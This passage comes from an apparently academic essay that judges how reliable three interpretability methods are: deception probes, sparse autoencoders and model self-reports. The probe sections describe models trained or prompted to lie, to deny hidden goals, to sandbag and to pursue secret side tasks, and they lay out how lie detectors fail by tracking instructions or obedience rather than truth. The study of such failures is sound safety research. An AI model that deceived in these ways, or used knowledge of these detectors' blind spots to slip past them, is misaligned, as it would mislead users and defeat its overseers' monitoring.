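For the largest model, belief in the probe's output at layer 27 is well supported on plain answers but unsupported on stylised ones, while at layer 34 it has decent support on both. Natarajan and colleagues found that the layer barely mattered, but they compared only three layers and did not vary the style. Whether the description should include the layer seems to depend on which inputs we consider.

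### A different property all along

Kumar's data also show a problem that does not depend on new inputs. When Kumar told models to lie, they still gave the right answer in 29% to 41% of cases, according to a rough check that searched each answer for the correct words. The probes scored these failed lies as high as the successful ones. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for failed ones. As Kumar says, the probe detects the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model follows it.

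If that probe flagged every answer that followed a deceptive instruction and no others, a reader who concluded from a flag that someone had told the model to deceive would always be right. But the 4-billion-parameter model lied successfully only 59% of the time, so a reader who concluded that the answer was false would be right only that often. Restricting the type to plain factual questions wouldn't make the second conclusion more reliable, because all the questions were already of that kind. Kumar suggests that such a probe could still be useful for monitoring intent.

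We can separate the two kinds of failure by what would restore a high rate of true beliefs. If a probe fails on new inputs, we can keep the same belief and measure reliability over a narrower class of inputs. If the probe detected a different property all along, we have to change the belief to one about that property. Such beliefs would have been true at a high rate on the old inputs and would remain so on the new ones.

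We often cannot tell from the old inputs which property a probe detects. Jayabahu built a game to show this. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. In conversations with allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be detecting either. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposites, so a probe's AUROC for the bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

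Jayabahu used rewards to train a copy of Gemma 2 9B until it deceived rivals every time. On conversations with rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies averaged 0.006 for the secret bit, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the bit perfectly. They had about twice as many examples, and the prompt states the bit outright, so their success shows only that the activations still carried the bit, not that the model believed or used it. Anyone who took the ally-trained probe for a truth probe might infer from its results alone that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

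More tests with allies would not have exposed the problem. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 for the secret bit and the other 0.986. On ally conversations alone, "the bit is 1" and "the prescribed answer is 1" are equally reliable beliefs, however narrowly we describe the process. Their reliability differs once the evaluation includes rivals.

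Test sets for deception differ in whether they can reveal this sort of confusion. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, distinguish context-defined from content-defined deception. The honest and deceptive versions of a context-defined pair have the same model answer and differ only in the instructions or background, while those of a content-defined pair share a scenario and differ only in the answer. A probe that merely detects deceptive instructions can do very well on context-defined pairs, but it can't distinguish the two versions of a content-defined pair because their instructions are the same.

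von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, turned one kind of test into the other. They asked three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers from these characters and from the ordinary assistant. At first, every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true answer followed the assistant's. The probe with Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-pair design scored 0.862 on Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers placed the true answers after the characters' prompts as well, it scored 0.438. The probe that uses "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

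The researchers suspected that the probes were partly tracking whether an answer followed instructions. To test this, they asked the model for sums such as 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets, and supplied either the correct answer in round brackets or a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 at picking out the correct answers. The exception scored 0.956, but its output was reversed on some other tests, and it scored 0.000 on one. For most of these probes, "this answer follows instructions" would have been a more reliable conclusion here than "this answer is true".

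Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts and on questions the model had been told to answer wrongly. It scored 1.000 on the arithmetic test, unsurprisingly, since they had designed the training to separate truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 on the characters' answers is more impressive. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but it scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt.

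### Lies that nobody asked for

Most of these probes were trained on lies the model was instructed to tell, but developers worry mainly about lies it tells spontaneously. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two in Llama 3.1 70B. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to. A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones, while the best score in the other direction was 0.918.

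That loss is small for the belief "the model is being deceptive", but it is larger for beliefs about the kind of deception. Luikham also trained probes to classify whether the model had made something up, left something out or been honest. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, where random guessing among the three options would get 33%. Probes trained on spontaneous lies identified 93% and 77%. Someone using a probe trained on instructed lies may therefore have decent grounds for believing that the model deceived someone, but none for believing that it made something up.

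*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a much worse result. Its detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies of an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those of a 70-billion-parameter model. The two studies used different models, scenarios and detectors, so it is hard to say what accounts for the gap. The type "a probe on spontaneous lies" is evidently still too broad to have one useful reliability score.

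In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) investigated why a probe trained on one dataset can fail on others. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.936 on the first two and 0.869 on the third. The activations therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe had learned a way of extracting it that worked less well on these datasets.

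Yoo and Skapars broke the activations down into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most. Using only 8 to 15 of these on average, a probe trained on role play performed nearly as well as probes trained on the test data. But they chose the components using labelled test data, so this probe is also an oracle. They then asked a language model to read examples for each component and pick the ones that seemed to capture something general. Using the 19 it chose raised the score on one insider-trading dataset from 0.706 to 0.881, but the score on sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662.

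They think the original probe relied heavily on surface features of the role-play scenarios. This seems to be partly a failure on new inputs and partly a case of detecting a different property, because the probe's score mixes signs of deception with signs of a certain kind of story. Obedience is a better candidate for a detected property than "deception in role play", because it predicts how a probe will score on cases that nobody has tried yet, such as sums in brackets, while "deception in role play" only restates where the probe worked. This difference matters because one might object that the distinction between the two kinds of failure is empty, since we can describe any probe that fails on new inputs as a good detector of some odd property.

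### Broader training, and whose lie it is

So far, probes meant to detect deception in general have done badly outside their training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues give the strongest evidence that such probes can do better. Their training set covers 28 kinds of transcript. They made about three-quarters of the transcripts by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to existing material and supplying a true or false reply. Nearly all of the training set is off-policy, meaning that the target model did not write the text. This could make the probe less reliable, because it has to work on text that the target model does write.

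Even so, their best probe scored 0.987 at detecting when a model acting as an agent was secretly working on a side task, and scores were still rising when the training data ran out. The researchers also tested eight versions of a model that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. On five of them, the probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 at distinguishing false denials from true ones. Its lowest score, 0.63, was on a version meant to underperform in mathematics. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal, and the score rose to 0.93 once the context included an example of the behaviour.

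Natarajan and colleagues used linear probes and a training set of about 200 facts, so the two studies do not contradict each other. But both studies' probes belong to the type "probes for deception in general". The reliability of that type depends on which probes people happen to have built, and it would have looked much worse before Hollinsworth and colleagues built theirs. The poor performance of older probes does not make a flag from one of the new probes less trustworthy, which is a good reason to include the training data in the type.

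It also matters which model a probe reads. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that reads GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as that model processes transcripts of Google's Gemini at work. The probe scored 0.979 at detecting falsification by Gemini. A flag can support the belief that Gemini's transcript contains a falsification, but because the activations come from GLM, it doesn't directly show whether Gemini knew.

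Whether the probe counts as reliable depends on the threshold here too. With a threshold that flags 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, but with one that flags 1%, it caught only 18.9%. The stricter threshold cut correct flags by two-thirds and false flags by half, so the share of flags that are correct would probably fall, whereas a stricter threshold usually raises it.

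Even with one model and one threshold, it may be unclear what counts as a correct flag. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with users of the free version. With business customers, their probe separated false denials from honest ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.997. With free users, the model denied the same goal, but the probe caught only 2% of these denials at a threshold that wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free users may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, the denial isn't a lie, and the probe was right not to flag it.

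Von Klinski and colleagues made the opposite choice for their flat-earthers and physicians. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would consistently say, whatever the character believes, because users see the same false claim either way. A probe that follows the character's beliefs is unreliable by that standard, but it could be very reliable on the same transcripts if judged by the character's own beliefs. Describing the process more narrowly would not settle this, because the disagreement is about which of the resulting beliefs are true.

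## Sparse autoencoders: judging the method, the trained dictionary or the single feature

An active SAE feature can lead to several beliefs, and these can differ in how often they are true. In one of the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained, a feature has the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations". When it becomes active on a passage, a researcher might conclude that the passage contains such a citation, or that the target model has a separate internal unit for such citations. Someone else might count the episode as one more success for SAEs. Each belief goes most naturally with a different process type:

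| Process type | Belief it would support |
|---|---|
| Believing what SAEs indicate | SAEs show what models represent |
| Believing what this SAE, trained on this layer of this model, indicates | The items in this dictionary are the units that the model uses |
| Believing this feature's label whenever the feature is active | This passage contains a Supreme Court citation with a country's name |

The citation feature does well when judged by the last row. Paulo and Belrose had a language model predict from each label which passages activate the feature, and the citation feature's label scored 0.865 out of 1. But they then trained a second SAE, which differed only in its random seed, and paired the two SAEs' features. The citation feature's partner pointed in an almost unrelated direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.10 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The feature is therefore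 a fairly good indicator of such citations, but it is doubtful that the model has a separate unit for them.

### What training rewards

For an activation *x*, we can call the SAE's reconstruction *x̂*. In the standard version, training minimises the average, over many activations, of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₙ|).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the strengths of the active features, and a larger λ leads to fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active. One of them, TopK, keeps only the *k* strongest.

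This formula does not reward a feature for representing a single thing, having a true label, or affecting the model's later computation. Researchers hope that training for good reconstruction from few features will also produce these properties. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this hope on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each activation from about 20 of them, and trained four SAE designs, each with a dictionary of 3,200 features to match.

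When all the true features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

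The artificial features may have interfered with each other more than features in a real model do, which would make the task harder. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. But the artificial features were active independently of each other, which Korznikov and colleagues regard as making the task easier. If "training an SAE" is the relevant type, we have the no-distinction problem, because that type covers both a process that found nearly every feature and one that found 3 of 3,200 on the same data.

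### One verdict for the method

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection, and two performed badly. One measures whether removing a few features damages a probe for one class (a profession, say) without damaging the probes for other classes. At one setting, its score varied by 23% of its mean when Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE. The other measures whether removing features can rid a probe of a misleading correlation. At some settings, both scores fell as the SAE received more training, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse.

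The remaining tests were better but still distinguished poorly between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly greater than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine scores, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. The tests' rankings of very different SAEs were moderately correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but their rankings of similar ones were hardly correlated at all (0.08).

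This makes it hard to give the method a single reliability figure, though it doesn't show that SAEs are unreliable. The most dependable test in the audit uses 113 data sets, up from five in its older version, so better tests seem possible.

Tests of labels have a problem of their own. In van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the SAE stays the same while the steps for writing and scoring labels change. The researchers compared about 250 features on each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and calculated how much of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means that the same features score well each time, and a value near 0 means that the scores of individual features are mostly noise. These are the results for detection, in which a language model uses the label to predict which passages activate the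 feature:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random choice of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Detection was the most stable of the four scoring methods tested. On three of the four, the ten best features in one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten best in another draw about as much as chance would predict, or less. SAE design never accounted for more than 11% of the variation in scores.

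Some of the variation between collections of texts may be legitimate, because a feature for computer code can hardly do well on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found variation between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is weaker.

These results are compatible with Chanin's audit, in which the average label score of a fixed SAE varied by only 0.5% between runs. An average over many features can be steady while the individual scores vary a lot. We can therefore know a dictionary's average label score precisely and still have almost no idea whether a particular label is better or worse than average. A researcher who picks the ten "most interpretable" features for closer study relies on the individual scores.

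The values in the table measure how consistent the scores are, so most labels could be true even where the values are low. The values can also be low because the features hardly differ in quality. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, add that a label's score depends on both the quality of the feature and the quality of the process that wrote the label. For someone who reads the label, the labeling process seems to belong in the process type.

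### Dictionaries that training can hardly change

Korznikov and colleagues also measured how well an SAE scores when training can barely alter part of it. An SAE consists of an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which holds the directions in the dictionary. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained one SAE with a fixed random decoder, one whose decoder directions had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting points, and one whose encoder directions were random and fixed. They compared these with an ordinary SAE of the same design:

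| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing column gives the accuracy with which a single feature can classify texts, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Causal editing measures whether changing some features changes one fact about Paris in the model's output, such as the country it is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

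Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, and that current tests are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. In the last two columns, the SAE with a random decoder nearly matches the ordinary one on probing, and the SAE with a decoder kept near its starting values matches it on editing. These are the best baselines on each test, but neither does as well as the ordinary SAE on both. Across three layers and several designs, the ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though often by small margins.

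The SAE with a random encoder is the fairer baseline for labels, because a label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. Only about 30% of that SAE's features scored above 0.7. The SAE whose decoder stayed near its start had an average label score of 0.88, close to the ordinary SAE's 0.90, but its encoder trained freely. Its decoder had some freedom too, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a model feature at right angles to that starting direction.

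The label scores also give a rough reliability for the narrowest of our three types. The test used equal numbers of passages that did and did not activate the feature. Since average accuracy was 0.90, the labels must on average have fitted at least 80% of the activating passages, according to the language model that judged them. So a reader who takes an active feature's label as a description of the text will usually be right. The baselines cast doubt only on the further belief that the dictionary contains the model's own units, because an SAE that could not have found most of those units can get similar scores.

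### What happens when someone trains the dictionary again

If an SAE finds the model's own units, training it again should produce much the same dictionary. The 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B falls far short of that. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, using SAEs with about 33,000 features, the overlap was 42%. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as they compared more SAEs. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others.

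The unshared features could also be units of the model, since two SAEs might each have found a different part of a much longer list, so the 30% should not be read as the share of features that are real. But in that case each dictionary leaves out a great deal, and a researcher who concludes that a model does not represent something because its dictionary has no such feature will often be wrong. For dictionaries trained this way, either many features are not units of the model, or many units of the model are missing from the dictionary, or both.

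Averaging over seeds does not tell us which dictionary to trust. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers who study something across random seeds implicitly treat whatever is specific to one seed as noise. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to train an SAE, but someone who already has a trained SAE and a label from it might reasonably want the record of that SAE, including its peculiarities.

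More training data makes dictionaries more alike, but SAEs reach good reconstruction well before their dictionaries match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full version. But for one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features closely matched those of the full version at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the two dictionaries will converge with more data if several conditions hold, including that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features, apart from their order. If equally good solutions contain different features, the theorem gives no reason to expect convergence.

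The most detailed study of these differences is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). It measured how often each feature reappeared across 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. About 52% of the features were "stable", meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. The 52% is not directly comparable with the earlier 30%, because the model was smaller, the dictionary had only 16,384 items, and a match required only similar decoder directions.

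Stability also depended on the SAE's design. With the standard penalty instead of TopK, 81% of features were stable and 0.3% unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance rather than 89%. Training the TopK version for longer reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Stable features also contributed more than unstable ones to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions of the next word. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable features from the reconstruction, both got only slightly worse. Removing a quarter as many stable features did far more damage. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and 39% of their labels contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. Given only a feature's label, GPT-5 could tell whether the feature was stable with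 88% accuracy.

"A stable feature of this dictionary" is therefore a useful type between the whole dictionary and the single feature. It is narrow enough to separate features that matter to reconstruction from those that hardly affect it, and broad enough to contain thousands of cases. Identifying stable features requires training several SAEs, which someone who downloads a single dictionary has not done. Stability is a form of consistency, so a stable feature could still have a false label in every run.

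### This feature or this subspace

A feature that fails to reappear may still reflect something real about the model. Some properties might occupy a plane or larger subspace instead of a single direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that in that case, standard training favours extra directions inside the subspace, even when the dictionary already has enough to describe it.

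To see why, suppose the activations for some property lie along a quarter of a circle with radius 1, and the dictionary has an item at each end, at right angles. Together, these two items can rebuild every point on the arc, but the midpoint needs a strength of 0.71 from each, for a penalty of 1.41λ. A third item pointing straight at the midpoint could rebuild it alone with a strength of 1, for a penalty of λ, so training favors adding it. The SAE has room for only a few such items, and if several ways of spacing them along the arc are about equally good, the random seed may determine which one it learns.

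Gerasimov and colleagues created this situation artificially by generating activations in a 32-dimensional space from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that shared a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. The features they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself tended to reappear. In GPT-2, too, the subspace occupied by one run's unstable features fit the unstable features of other runs well.

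On this evidence, "this subspace" looks like a better unit than "this feature" for some beliefs. Two researchers with different dictionaries may disagree about whether the model has a feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations while describing the same subspace with different sets of directions. If each said only that the activation had a large component in that subspace, they would agree and could both be right.

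But the region may be enormous. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective dimension of the unstable features in GPT-2 at 59% to 65% of the whole activation space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A belief that something is happening somewhere in more than half of the space is likely to be true mainly because it is so weak. Planes like the artificial one would be more informative, but someone has to find them in a real model first. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

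Korznikov and colleagues raise a more practical objection to defending SAEs on the ground that only groups of features are meaningful. Researchers label single features and change them one at a time, so this defense would undermine the main use of SAEs. In the paper's experiments, even when probes could use five features instead of one, ordinary SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3% to 8%.

For these reasons, the subspace is probably the right unit when a feature is unstable and the subspace is small. A stable feature with a well-tested label supports a more specific belief, and replacing it with a subspace would lose that specificity.

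### Meaningful results from an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a great many comparisons without correcting for their number. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. They passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several principal components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

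The probe may still have classified the reviews correctly, because a network with random weights produces different activations for different words, and words such as "awful" carry information about sentiment. But it would have been wrong to conclude that BERT had *learned* to represent sentiment, since this BERT had learned nothing. The type "a probe for sentiment on BERT's activations" can therefore yield mostly true beliefs about texts without revealing anything about what BERT learned in training.

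Méloux and colleagues propose comparing each result with results from the same network with random weights. If *B* is the number of random networks and *m* the number of them that score at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *m*) / (1 + *B*).

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The middle layers passed this test for parts of speech, and the final layers of Pythia-160M passed it for the locations of places. The test used only 20 random networks, so the smallest possible *p* was 1/21, or 0.048, and a layer had to beat all 20 to pass at the usual 5% level. The failure on sentiment is therefore weak evidence that the trained BERT doesn't represent sentiment.

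SAEs have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on copies with random weights. In many settings, the two groups of SAEs scored about equally well on both labels and reconstructions. In a control where each word received a new random representation every time it occurred, label scores fell to near chance. This suggests that labels on random networks score well because a word keeps the same representation each time it occurs.

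A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* offers a simple explanation of this kind, which is that SAEs on random networks still have many features that respond to a single word or part of a word, and "active on this word" is the easiest kind of label to get right. The thread also quotes an experiment from Anthropic's first SAE paper, in 2023, in which researchers found many such features in a one-layer model with random weights but could make little sense of the others.

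Heap and colleagues' data support this explanation. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers contain more abstract features, but not in random models. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost all the stable features disappeared, although label scores could still be high. So spread over tokens and stability are better evidence of what a model has learned than label scores are. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score cannot show that SAEs succeed on trained models, not that they fail.

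### When the set of inputs is small

One response to these mixed results is to judge a dictionary only on the texts we care about. Narrowing the inputs usually makes reconstruction easier, but interpretability researchers have pointed out informally that they can be narrowed too far. A single token in a single passage produces one activation, *x*, at a given layer. A dictionary whose only item points in the direction of *x* reconstructs it perfectly with one active feature, and we could give that feature any label. A dictionary of a hundred items can do the same for a hundred activations, and one as large as those Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B can do it for 73,728.

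This is the single-case problem in practice, and it is worse here because the score is perfect even if the explanation is false. Reconstruction error measures only how well the dictionary fits the activations. The resulting "features" would be useless for predicting what the model does with a new prompt.

How much this should worry us depends partly on how large models work internally. If a model handles many tasks with a few general algorithms, then a separate set of features for each kind of text probably misses those algorithms, however good each set looks on its own texts. If the model is instead a large collection of rough rules for particular situations, a narrow dictionary might describe some of them correctly. Researchers disagree about which of these is closer to the truth. Some explanations found on narrow sets of prompts have also worked fairly well on other prompts.

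New inputs of the same kind provide a partial check, since a dictionary that has only memorised its training activations will reconstruct new ones badly. No such check is possible with a single token, because any new input already belongs to a broader type.

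## Model self-reports: whether "introspection" is one process

Researchers had to find out by testing how often probes and SAEs are right. Self-reports seem to have a head start, because people relied on introspection long before anyone built a language model, and Goldman listed it with perception and memory among the good ways to form beliefs. This suggests an argument from established faculties:

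1. Introspection is a reliable human faculty.
2. A model that reports on itself is introspecting.
3. So a model's self-reports deserve similar trust.

The claim about humans treats everything people do when they examine their own minds as one process type with one rate of true beliefs. The claim about models assigns models' answers to the same type. Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if the type is about equally reliable in humans and models. Eagles and moles both see, but an eagle's accuracy is no reason to trust a mole's eyesight. Lyons proposes that two processes are the same only when they share an algorithm. On that view, someone would have to show that people and language models share one.

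Many self-reports don't fit the usual definition of introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes it as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states, though it notes that no simple characterisation is widely accepted. But whether a model would lie under pressure is a question about a situation that hasn't arisen. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls the ability to answer such questions self-modelling or self-knowledge, and uses "introspection" only for access to internal states. In this sense, a model that predicts its own behaviour isn't introspecting, so people's good record at noticing pains or colours isn't evidence about whether its prediction is accurate.

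### How reliable human introspection is

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) grants that some judgments about one's own experience are very hard to get wrong, such as the judgment that one is having an experience of red while looking at a bright red object in good light. But he thinks people make gross mistakes about much of their current experience, even when they reflect calmly and carefully.

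One of Schwitzgebel's examples is the edge of the visual field. Most people he asks believe that they see a fairly wide area clearly at any moment, perhaps a square foot of desk. Yet the eye picks up fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Someone who stares straight ahead and slowly moves a playing card in from the side can't tell a jack from a queen until the card is surprisingly close to the centre. This shows a limit of eyesight, and experience could in principle be sharper, but Schwitzgebel suspects that people are simply mistaken. They look at the stapler to check whether it is clear, do the same with the pen, and conclude that both were clear at once. He finds emotions no easier to judge. When his wife remarks that he seems angry about the dishes, he reflects sincerely, finds no anger, and is usually wrong.

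Bayne's *Introspective Insecurity* points out that pessimism about introspection can be local, applying to some kinds of experience and not others. *Introspective Humility* (2010), by Bayne and Maja Spener, offers a way to tell these kinds apart. The judgment that one is having an experience of red is "scaffolded" because one is also ready to judge that something in front of one is red. A "freestanding" judgment, such as one about how a thought feels, has no such support. Engel's commentary *I just knew that!* praises the local view for not hastily dismissing a source of information that people use every day. Spener's *Calibrating Introspection* (2015) also recommends moderate scepticism, because philosophers and psychologists often overestimate introspection but rejecting it wholesale is not credible.

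Some of the disagreement is about which errors to count. Peels defends introspection against arguments from experiments on change blindness, in which people fail to notice large changes in a scene. He replies, in part, that some of the experiments behind such arguments do not concern introspective beliefs. If he is right, those errors bear on the reliability of a different process type.

Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Introspection, What?*, denies that there is a single process to assess. He compares introspection to taking in a poster at a conference. People have no special faculty for this, so they look, listen to the author, ask questions, and think about what it would make sense to claim. When he tries to work out what he is feeling, he notices his pursed lips, remembers a deadline, and watches whether thinking about it makes him tenser. He suspects that settling on the label "deadline anxiety"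 may have turned a vague tension into that feeling.

A mixture of processes could still be right most of the time, so this doesn't by itself refute the claim that human introspection is reliable. Differences in accuracy between topics are a stronger objection. If people are accurate about the colour they are seeing but inaccurate about what they are feeling, a single reliability figure for both depends on how many judgments of each kind we count. Safety researchers most want to ask models about motives, feelings and dispositions, which are among the topics on which people's own reports are least trusted.

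### Concepts planted in a model's activations

To check a report about an internal state, a researcher needs to know the state by some other means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* solves this by creating the state, with a method called concept injection. The researcher records the activations *h* just before a model responds to "Tell me about bread", for example, and subtracts the average for other words:

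*v* = *h*(bread) − average *h*(other words).

Adding a multiple of *v* to a model's activations in a new conversation injects the concept. The researchers explained to several Claude models that this could happen, then asked whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect an injected thought.

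A positive answer from this model is therefore much better evidence than a negative one. In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, a model with this record would detect and name 20 concepts and raise no false alarms. If it answered no in the remaining 180 trials, only 100 of those answers, or 56%, would be correct. The reliability of its positive answers also depends on how common injections are. Seeing no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, if only one conversation in a hundred contained an injection, about 94% of the model's positive answers would be false.

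Besides accuracy, the paper requires grounding, which means that an introspective report must depend causally on the state it describes. Injection tests this directly, because the researcher changes the state and sees whether the report changes. The same injections did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, which is evidence against a general bias toward saying yes.

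Success also varied with the injected concept and the prompt. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". When asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no explanation of the experiment, the model answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of 50 answers with an injection hinted at the injected concept. A single answer can also contain claims with very different support. Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected concept related to shouting, but added that it felt "overly intense", which nobody can verify and the model may have made up.

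In another experiment, the researcher inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. If the researcher had also injected "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own, sometimes with an invented explanation. Its claim that it meant to say "bread" was then based on its activations but false about where the word came from. This effect was strongest when the injection was slightly over halfway through the network, whereas the model was best at detecting injected thoughts about two-thirds of the way through. The paper infers that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of report. Schwitzgebel holds a similar view of human introspection.

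### What a correct report is about

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detecting an injection shows awareness of it. In the original design, something was unusual in every trial with altered activations, so a model could score just as well by detecting only that something was unusual. They added trials that pushed a model towards a concept with prompt text such as "You are obsessed with X", without altering its activations.

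This test could not be run on the Claude models, but Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B showed the original pattern of very few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Both models also frequently labelled the prompts about obsession as injections, and they still couldn't tell these prompts from injections when given a separate option for manipulation by text. For these models, "something unusual is pushing me towards this concept" may be a fairly reliable report, but "someone has altered my activations" is not. Kumar's deception probe had a similar problem, since it detected the instruction to lie rather than the lie.

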